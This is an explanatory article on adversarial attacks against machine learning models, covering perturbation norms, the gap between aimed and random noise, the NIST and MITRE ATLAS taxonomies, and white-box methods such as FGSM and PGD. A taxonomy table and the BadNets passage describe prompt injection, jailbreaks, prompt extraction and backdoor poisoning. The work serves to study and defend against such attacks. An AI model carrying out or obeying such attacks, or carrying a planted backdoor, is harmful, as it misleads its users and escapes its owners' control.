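# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models: how they are categorised and designed, and how they differ from random perturbations

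## What an adversarial attack is and what counts as a random perturbation

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine learning model fail. The attacker alters something the model depends on, such as the image it receives or the data it learns from, and chooses the change for its effect on the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists cases in which altered images caused self-driving cars to swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs. It concludes that machine learning systems remain vulnerable to such attacks despite the field's progress.

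Random alterations, such as noise from a cheap camera sensor, also affect a model's inputs. An alteration chosen by an attacker may make a model fail even when a random one of the same size hardly changes its output.

### Scores, loss and gradient

Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each becomes a list of 784 numbers.

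A strip of three pixels is enough to show the working parts. Take the strip x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) and a simple task: decide which end is brighter, left or right. The correct answer here is "left". Suppose that training has produced a classifier with the score

g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1.1

which outputs "left" when the score is positive and "right" when it is negative. The score of this strip is 0.3, so the output is correct. The classifier is not perfect, since it gives weight to the middle pixel, which has nothing to do with the task, but it could still do well on most strips.

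The decision boundary is the set of strips whose score is exactly zero. Here it is a plane cutting through the cube of all possible strips. A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score, so its boundaries lie where the top two scores tie. In a neural network, which passes the input through many layers of simple functions, the boundaries can be curved.

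Training keeps the pixels fixed and changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the scores favour a wrong answer. A common loss for two classes, when the correct class has the positive score, is log(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.55 for the strip. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and calculates how fast the loss would change as each pixel changes. These rates make up the gradient, which is about (−0.85, −0.43, +0.43) for the strip, so darkening the left and middle pixels and brightening the right one will increase the loss.

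### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation is the change added to an input, written as a list of the same length. Adding (−0.4, 0, +0.3) to the strip gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.6). Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, and three norms dominate the literature:

- The l0 norm counts the values that changed. For (−0.4, 0, +0.3) it is 2.
- The l2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.
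- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 0.4.

The budget, usually written epsilon, is the largest perturbation that an attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. The choice of norm determines which kinds of change fit within the budget. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains that, for images, an l-infinity limit bounds the change to each pixel without restricting how many pixels change, while the l2 norm can stay small when many pixels change slightly. An l0 limit restricts only the number of altered pixels, each of which may go from black to white.

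Two perturbations can therefore have the same size in one norm and different sizes in another. The perturbations (0.1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both have an l-infinity size of 0.1, but their l2 sizes are 0.1 and 0.17. The gap is much wider on an MNIST digit, where changing one pixel by 0.1 gives an l2 size of 0.1 and changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

### The unchanged label

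The perturbation (−0.4, 0, +0.3) lowers the strip's score to −0.8 and switches the output to "right". This output is correct, because the right end is now brighter. The smaller perturbation (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1), which follows the signs of the gradient, produces the strip (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) and a score of −0.1. The output is again "right", but it is now wrong because the left end is still brighter.

Only the smaller perturbation yields an adversarial example, which is an input changed on purpose so that the model errs, though the correct answer stays the same. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines this using a human judge. An altered input is adversarial if the judge and the network agree on the original input, the altered input lies within a set distance of the original, and the judge gives both inputs the same label while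 the network gives them different labels.

Researchers rarely have a person check whether each altered image still fits its label. They generally assume that every image within a small enough distance of the original does. This assumption is safe when the change is too faint to see, but less so as the allowed distance grows. Distance in pixel values is also only a rough measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large l2 change that no viewer would notice.

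An adversarial perturbation can be visible. Some researchers look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output, while others limit the perturbation's size and look for the most damaging one within that limit. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal perturbations are suited to studying a model's sensitivity, but that a real attacker would rather make the model confidently wrong than barely wrong.

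### Three kinds of random noise

Random noise here means a perturbation drawn from a fixed distribution without using knowledge of the model. Experiments mostly use three kinds.

Gaussian noise changes each pixel by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve has standard deviation σ and the image has n pixels, the l2 size of the noise is close to σ√n. For a 784-pixel image, it typically differs from that value by only two or three per cent.

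The experimenter picks a random point on a sphere by dividing the same Gaussian draw by its length and multiplying the result by the desired radius. Every direction is then equally likely, and the perturbation's l2 size is exactly that radius.

A random-sign perturbation either adds epsilon to each pixel or subtracts it, with equal probability and independently of the other pixels. Every pixel changes by the maximum allowed, so the perturbation's l-infinity size is exactly epsilon.

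| Perturbation of a 784-pixel image | l2 size | l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random signs, epsilon 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about 2.8 | about 0.33 |
| Random direction, radius 2.8 | 2.8 | about 0.33 |

These sizes are for the noise before clipping. Experimenters often clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which shrinks the noise. The reduction can be large on MNIST because most of the pixels are black.

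A fair comparison of adversarial and random perturbations must first specify the norm used to match their sizes. Suppose an attack changes every pixel by 0.1 and is compared with Gaussian noise whose largest change is also 0.1. The noise has an l2 norm of about 0.8, compared with 2.8 for the attack. If the noise does less harm, part of the reason may be its smaller l2 norm.

Random signs remove that problem for the three-pixel strip. With epsilon at 0.1 there are eight sign patterns, all with the same l2 and l-infinity size. Only (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1) changes the output. In the other seven, the pixels' effects on the score partly cancel or move it the wrong way. A random choice of signs therefore succeeds one time in eight, while an attacker who knows the gradient succeeds every time. In larger images the attacker's advantage can grow with the square root of the number of pixels.

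### From spam filters to neural networks

The first attacks of this kind were on email filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied a naive Bayes spam filter, which sums a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. Their simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add as many as 20 words to a message, starting with those most typical of legitimate mail. The filter let through 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it.

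That experiment had no random control, but Lowd and Meek soon included one in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They used messages labelled by Hotmail users to train a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also sums word weights but learns them differently. They then estimated how many words an attacker would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in spam did work, and the attacker needed 112 of them against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. When the attacker could also send test messages to the filter, 29 and 9 words were enough, respectively, although finding them took more than 60,000 test messages.

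Both kinds of filter are linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum, like the strip's. For some years it seemed that classifiers with curved boundaries might be safer. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried their most aggressive evasion strategy on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and it worked on 0.025 per cent of the files. However, the strategy suited linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence of how the detector would fare against an attack designed for it.

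Such an attack appeared the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote. The attack computes the gradient of the classifier's score and moves the input step by step in the direction that lowers it. The method applies to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks. In a demonstration on MNIST, it altered a "3" until a classifier labelled it a "7", although the result only weakly resembled a 7. On PDF files, where the attack could only add keywords, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. Nonlinear detectors required more additions, but they too failed.

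Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues arrived at gradient-based perturbations independently in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to understand what deep networks learn, not to solve a security problem, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected to see changes to the background or the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples".

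### The comparison with Gaussian noise

Szegedy and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from the size of the perturbation alone. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks, two on one half and one on the other. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made it misclassify each test image. They also added Gaussian noise of nearly the same average size to the same images. They reported size as the root mean square change per pixel, which for an MNIST image is the l2 size divided by 28.

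| Network | Average size of aimed perturbation | Error on clean images | Error with noise of size 0.06 | Error with noise of size 0.1 | Error with aimed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained on half 1 | 0.062 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Second, trained on half 1 | 0.059 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Third, trained on half 2 | 0.058 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 100% |

The 100 per cent figures follow from the method, because the search continued until each image was misclassified. The experiment measured how small a perturbation this took and how much the same amount of noise affected the error rate. An l2 size of about 1.7 was enough to make the first network misclassify every test image, while noise of that size added 0.2 percentage points to its error rate.

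Even much stronger random noise caused fewer errors than the aimed perturbations. In a separate test, Szegedy and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white and about 16 times the size of the aimed perturbations. The digits became hardly readable, but 51 per cent of them still received the correct label.

Perturbations made for one network also caused more errors in another than noise did. Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations made for the first network to a size of 0.1 and fed the resulting images to the third network, which had been trained on entirely different images. Its error rate was 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise of the same size.

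The experiment used only small networks on simple digits, and it matched the two kinds of perturbation by average l2 size, not image by image. But a size mismatch of a few per cent cannot explain the gap between 2 and 100 per cent.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling almost never hits, yet are close to virtually every image, much as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. They said they did not understand how often such examples occur. Serban and colleagues report that later work found the pockets to be relatively large and continuous, which does not fit well with the comparison to rational numbers. It therefore remains unclear why the source of a perturbation matters so much more than its size.

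## How attacks are categorised

Perturbing a trained model's input is one kind of adversarial attack. Other attackers corrupt the data a model learns from, copy the model, or find out whose records it learned from. Vassilev and colleagues wrote a taxonomy for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to give all these attacks a common vocabulary. They classify an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They published the current edition in March 2025, and NIST had not revised it by mid-November 2026.

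### Type of system and stage of the life cycle

A predictive system, such as a spam filter, outputs a label or a number. A generative system produces text, images or other content. Some attacks work on both types. For example, an attacker can corrupt the training data of a spam filter or a chatbot. Other attacks depend on a weakness of generative systems. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, so an attacker can disguise one as the other.

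Attacks can occur at either stage of a model's life cycle. During training, when the model learns its weights, an attacker may control part of the data, the labels, the weights or the code. During deployment, when people use the model, the attacker can alter inputs or study outputs.

Developers usually train a generative model on a vast amount of data, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set. Different organisations often carry out the two steps, which gives attackers more places to intervene. For example, some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

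The training and deployment stages overlap when a system keeps learning after release. Google continuously updated its Gmail spam filter with newly received mail, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison it.

### Goal

An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, so adversarial examples belong in this category. An attack on privacy exposes restricted information, including the model's weights and design as well as information about the people in its training data. Traditional computer security would call this an attack on confidentiality.

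For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. They treat misuse as one category because attackers often use the same techniques whatever content the owner wants to block.

### Capabilities

The taxonomy has six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems:

- Training data control is the ability to insert or modify some of the training examples.
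- Model control is the ability to change the model's weights, for instance by sending harmful updates to a model that many participants train together.
- Testing data control is the ability to change the inputs that the deployed model receives.
- Label limit means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples.
- Source code control is the ability to modify the training code or the software libraries it uses.
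- Query access is the ability to send inputs to the model and see its answers.

Unlike the others, label limit describes something the attacker cannot do. This restriction is common in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database but antivirus software supplies the label. Poisoning under this restriction is called a clean-label attack.

For generative systems, the listed attacker capabilities are training data control, model control, query access and resource control. Resource control is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model reads while running.

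### Knowledge

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send it queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

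An attacker's knowledge of a model differs from their capability. Someone who downloads a public model has white-box knowledge because they can read every weight, but they cannot change the copy that a company is running. An attacker's knowledge can grow during an attack, since enough queries may reveal much of how the model behaves.

### The main classes of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage | Goal |
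|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a trained model errs | Deployment | Integrity |
| Availability poisoning | Corrupts the training data so that the model performs badly on inputs in general | Training | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts the training data so that the model errs on a few chosen inputs | Training | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Teaches the model to give a chosen output whenever an input contains a trigger, then adds the trigger to inputs | Both | Mostly integrity |
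| Model poisoning | Changes the model's weights directly instead of its data | Training | Availability or integrity |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model use much more time or energy | Deployment | Availability |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy |
| Property inference | Learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute | Deployment | Privacy |
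| Data reconstruction | Recovers the content of training records | Deployment | Privacy |
| Model extraction | Uses queries to learn a model's design or weights, or to build a working copy | Deployment | Privacy |
| Prompt injection | Adds text that overrides the instructions of a generative system's designer | Deployment | Any of the four |
| Prompt extraction | Gets a generative system to reveal its hidden instructions | Deployment | Privacy |
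| Jailbreak | Uses prompts to get past restrictions on a generative model's outputs | Deployment | Misuse |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Trains a generative model further to remove its restrictions | Training | Misuse |

Prompt injection may be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's user and types the injected text. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in a web page or document that the system reads for a user, who is often the victim.

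Backdoor attacks involve both the training and test stages. In BadNets, the first attack of this kind on image classifiers, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained network then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker had to control training data to create the association and test data to use it. Vassilev and colleagues write that no other attacks in the literature need control of both.

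In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the classifier errs when someone adds a particular pattern to an image. This final step resembles evasion, but the same pattern might have no effect on a clean model. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code or the weights, so backdoor attacks appear under several attacker capabilities.

### Finer divisions of evasion

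Researchers further divide evasion attacks into targeted attacks, meant to produce one chosen wrong answer, and untargeted attacks, meant to produce any wrong answer. An attack designed to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign is targeted. The distinction doesn't apply to the three-pixel classifier described earlier, because it has only two possible outputs and so only one possible wrong answer for each input.

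Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input, but a universal attack uses one perturbation for many. For one linear classifier, adding (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1) to any three-pixel strip lowers the score by 0.4, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of black or white. This switches the output for every such strip with a score between 0 and 0.4. Universal perturbations also exist for neural networks, and researchers found a universal attack on Cylance's commercial malware detector.

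A one-step attack calculates the gradient once and uses it to change the input, while an iterative attack takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Recalculating is useful for neural networks because their gradient can point in different directions at different inputs, whereas in the three-pixel classifier the direction is the same everywhere.

Digital attacks change the numbers that the model receives. Physical attacks change an object in front of the camera, so the perturbation has to survive differences in distance, angle and lighting. Researchers have misled face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames and road sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

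Evasion attacks also differ in the constraint on the attacker. Most research uses a budget in some norm, but a change to a computer program must also leave the program working, and a change to a sentence should preserve its meaning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five kinds of constraint by looking at what real attackers need:

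- With an indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker receives an input and may make only changes that a person cannot detect.
- With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker also receives a particular input, but may change it visibly if the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will put up with it.
- With a non-suspicious input, the attacker may present anything that looks genuine to a person. A disguise that gets someone past both a face recognition camera and a guard is an example.
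- With a content-constrained input, the attacker may build anything that delivers a certain message or function, as spammers and malware authors do.
- With an unconstrained input, the attacker may present anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has no one to deceive except the phone.

Someone other than the attacker chooses the starting point only in the indistinguishable and content-preserving cases. In the others, the attacker may create the input from scratch, and the size of a perturbation has no clear meaning.

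### Two other schemes

Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in 2006. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack probes or exploits the finished model. The scheme also separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability, and targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this last distinction with two spammers, one who needs to get a particular message through a filter and one who will settle for any message.

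"Targeted" has two meanings. For Barreno and colleagues, and in the phrase "targeted poisoning", it describes an attack aimed at particular inputs. In research on evasion, it usually describes an attack meant to produce a particular wrong answer. An attack on one particular stop sign that accepts any wrong label is targeted in the first, older sense but untargeted in the second.

Barreno and colleagues' scheme is useful for a quick analysis of a learning algorithm because the algorithm's designer first needs to know whether an attacker can reach the training data. The NIST taxonomy keeps this division as its two stages and adds the detail researchers need to state exactly what an attacker knows and can do.

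ATLAS, a knowledge base for security teams from the US research organisation MITRE, describes what attackers do during an operation. It groups their techniques under tactics, which are the immediate aims the techniques serve. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics in release 2026.07, including reconnaissance, gaining access to a model and stealing data. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI.

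ATLAS changes more often than the NIST taxonomy. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. It also describes a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded the coverage of language models and AI agents.

Each technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced to record the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Other techniques are rated "Demonstrated" or "Realized", so a security team can separate attacks with a track record from those known mainly from papers.

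The same word can mean different things in the two schemes. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* entry includes deepfakes shown to a system meant to receive authentic data, such as a face recognition login. A deepfake may be an entirely new image, with no original input and no perturbation to measure.

### Three attacks on every dimension

Three examples illustrate these schemes. In the first, an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. In the second, an attacker poisons a spam filter, as Nelson and colleagues did in 2008, by sending it spam full of words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate messages. In the third, an attacker sends many queries to an online model and trains a copy on its outputs.

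| | Altered road sign | Poisoned spam filter | Copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive | Predictive | Predictive |
| Stage | Deployment | Training | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
| Capability | Testing data control | Training data control | Query access |
| Knowledge | White-box | White-box | Black-box |
| NIST class | Evasion | Availability poisoning | Model extraction |
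| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Exploratory, with no category for privacy |
| ATLAS tactic | AI Attack Staging | AI Attack Staging | Exfiltration |

ATLAS puts the road sign attack and the spam filter attack under the same tactic because crafting adversarial data and poisoning a model are both ways of preparing an attack. The NIST taxonomy separates them by the stage of machine learning they target and by the attacker's goal.

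The spam attacks also show that it is hard to tell an attack's category from the altered input alone. The attackers in the early spam experiments added innocent words to spam so that a trained filter would let it through, which is evasion. Nelson and colleagues added innocent words to spam so that a filter still in training would learn to block legitimate mail, which is poisoning. The attackers who sent millions of emails to Gmail were also poisoning a filter, but they wanted it to let their later messages through, so theirs was an integrity attack.

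An attack may begin with extraction, in which the attacker copies a model, and end with evasion of the original. An attacker who has only black-box knowledge of the original has white-box knowledge of the copy and can use it to design adversarial examples, some of which may transfer to the original. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model to imitate Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to evade the real one.

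### Where random failures fall

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes random failures and flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. For example, it does not cover a car's classifier misreading a stop sign because of dirt. The same marks would be an evasion attack if someone had painted them to fool the classifier, even though the camera would record the same pixels.

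Gilmer and colleagues make the same distinction. Under the definition they adopt, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever its other properties. They add that a self-driving car has to cope with misread signs even without an adversary, since wind knocks signs over and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

The taxonomy therefore separates attacks from accidents by intention, while the distinction between aimed and random perturbations depends on how the perturbation was chosen. The two distinctions usually agree, but an attacker could add random noise to a file in the hope of getting it past a detector. Under NIST's categories, this would be a black-box evasion attack, even though the perturbation is random.

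Attacks made without any information about the model may be common in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes simple "blind" perturbations, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it, as the most practical attacks on systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders rarely have access to such a detector's gradients, and the measurements it uses depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely.

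### Research categories and real attackers

The finer divisions of evasion mostly describe ways of solving an optimisation problem, which real attackers may not be doing. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research and practice have diverged. They worked with large companies on three case studies, one of which concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. The detector combines several models that examine an image of the page, and it sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

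According to Vassilev and colleagues' summary of the study, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. They examined the 100 by hand and found no sign of optimisation. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image.

This is good evidence about what many evaders do, but the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A page that made the detector confidently wrong would not have appeared, so the study cannot rule out that a few attackers used optimisation and succeeded completely.

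In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks, mostly to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. People used masks, deepfakes or pictures of others. In a later case, prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified.

Gilmer and colleagues raise a related objection to research on defences. They found well over fifty papers with nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may add a perturbation no larger than epsilon in some norm. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers had to keep their changes undetectable. A less noticeable attack might be an advantage, but an attacker who failed with a tiny perturbation could try a larger one or start from a different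 input.

Gilmer and colleagues use the stop sign as their main example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Malware authors have no reason to limit themselves to a few changes to a randomly chosen file, because they can rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam from their criticism of norms, because it gave a realistic reason for limiting the number of changes.

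The best reply is that worst-case tests measure a property of the model, whether or not any attacker behaves like the test. The standard test looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage to an input x with correct label y:

δ* = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. The tester then counts how often the model misclassifies x + δ*. If the search always found an error when one existed, this would give the share of inputs within epsilon of a mistake. An attacker limited to perturbations no larger than epsilon could not succeed on any of the remaining inputs, with or without gradients. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box attacks on similar grounds. They accept that the assumptions are very strong, but say the main purpose is to test systems and defences against worst-case adversaries.

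An attacker without gradients may be able to imitate one who has them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. In response to the objection that real attackers do not do this, the paper suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. The paper assumes this without having observed it, but it is plausible wherever an attacker can test many variants.

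Another reason to test against the worst case is that the attacker often acts after the defender has finished the model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them. An attacker who adapts to each new model produces no fixed distribution. Cropping and blurring may work today, but a defender can prepare for them by training on examples, which is impossible for a perturbation designed against the finished model.

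These replies justify using worst-case tests to measure a model's sensitivity, but they do not show that a small norm budget describes the threat to a deployed system well. An attacker who can exceed the budget gains nothing by staying within it.

If a tester's attack is weak, it misses errors and makes the model look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together showed 18 proposed defences to be less robust than their developers had reported. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a model that appears to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones has probably faced a poor white-box attack.

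## Designing an attack with full access to the model

A white-box attacker can compute a model's gradient at any input. For a neural network, this takes a forward pass, which computes the class scores, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how each input value affects the loss. The amount of computation an attack needs depends mainly on how many of these passes it makes.

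The main attacks are easiest to compare on a small model. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also turns its score into a probability. Suppose that one such classifier takes three pixels and has the score

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.5

The model outputs class A when the score g is positive and class B when it is negative, and the probability it gives to A is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) has a score of 0.1, so the model correctly outputs A. The attacker wants it to output B.

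### Smallest perturbation or largest loss

One approach is to look for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the output on x + δ being wrong and every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1

In a targeted attack, the output must also be a particular class t. The other approach, the standard test described earlier, searches for the largest loss within a budget.

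A search for the smallest perturbation gives a distance for each image, which a tester can use to calculate robust accuracy at every budget. A search for the largest loss covers only one budget but usually takes less computation. However, a high loss does not always mean an error. With ten classes, an image can have a high loss and still be classified correctly if the network gives all ten similar probabilities and the correct class has the highest.

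The three-pixel model is simple enough to solve exactly. The smallest size of a perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is 0.1/√6, or about 0.041, in the l2 norm and 0.1/4 = 0.025 in the l-infinity norm. In the l0 norm it is 1, since darkening the first pixel by slightly more than 0.05 is enough to cross the boundary.

No such formula exists for a large neural network, so attackers rely on approximate searches that can miss a perturbation even when one exists. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that a successful attack puts an upper bound on a model's robustness. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because that requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

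### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues were looking for the smallest perturbation. The condition that the output must be wrong is hard for an optimiser to handle, so they replaced it with a loss:

minimise c‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖ is the l2 size of the perturbation δ, and L(x + δ, t) is a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in the target class t. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves.

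The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises distance. In the three-pixel example, c = 20 is too high. The best perturbation has a length of 0.031 and leaves the score at 0.02, so the output is still A. With c = 10, the length is 0.060 and the score is −0.05, so the output changes, but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The solution lies on the boundary when c = 15. An attacker doesn't know this value in advance and has to solve the problem repeatedly with different values of c.

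This makes L-BFGS slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that training networks on adversarial examples had been impractical because L-BFGS took so much computation. They wanted a much faster method.

### The fast gradient sign method

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label y with respect to the pixels, then adds epsilon times the sign of each entry to the corresponding pixel. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and subtracts instead of adding.

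For the three-pixel input, the gradient of the loss is about (−0.95, +0.48, −0.48). With epsilon at 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which produces the input (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). The change to each pixel lowers the score by 0.1 times the size of that pixel's weight, so the score falls from 0.1 to −0.3 and the output becomes B. Three of the eight possible sign patterns change the output, so an attacker who chose the signs at random would have a three in eight chance of success.

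No other perturbation with an l-infinity size of 0.1 can lower this score more. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression. They based its design on the argument that neural networks also behave almost linearly.

The method was effective against the networks of the time. On MNIST, with epsilon at 0.25, it made a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent of the images with epsilon at 0.1.

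These figures are now mainly of historical interest. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that people can still read the digits, since nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or background. Their CIFAR-10 budget is not comparable with modern ones because they rescaled the pixel values before the attack.

A clear weakness of FGSM on neural networks is that it uses the gradient at x for the whole step, although the gradient only describes how the loss changes very close to x. If the loss curves, some pixels may move in the wrong direction. Carlini and Wagner found that this matters most in targeted attacks. They tried FGSM with many values of epsilon on an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and it reached a randomly chosen target class for only 2 per cent of images.

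### Projected gradient descent

An obvious remedy is an iterative attack. Kurakin and colleagues introduced an iterative version of FGSM in 2016, and Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack a year later under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

where α is the step size. The clip function moves any pixel that has gone more than epsilon from its original value back to that limit, and also keeps it between 0 and 1. If the budget is an l2 distance, the attacker normally steps along the gradient itself and shortens the total perturbation whenever its length exceeds epsilon.

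With epsilon at 0.1 and steps of 0.04, the attack on the three-pixel input goes as follows:

| Step | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.76) | −0.06 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28, 0.72) | −0.22 |
| 3, before clipping | (0.38, 0.32, 0.68) | −0.38 |
| 3, after clipping | (0.40, 0.30, 0.70) | −0.30 |

The third step would bring the total change to each pixel to 0.12, so the attacker clips that change back to 0.1. Further steps make no difference. PGD gives the same result as FGSM here because the score is linear. On a neural network, PGD is usually more effective than FGSM.

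Attackers usually start PGD from a random point within the budget instead of from x, then use the gradient to set the direction of each step. Starting from (0.56, 0.18, 0.85), which has a score of 0.29, the three-pixel attack takes four steps to reach the same corner. On a curved loss, different starting points can lead to different local maxima, where no small step increases the loss. The attacker therefore runs PGD from several random points and succeeds if any run produces an error.

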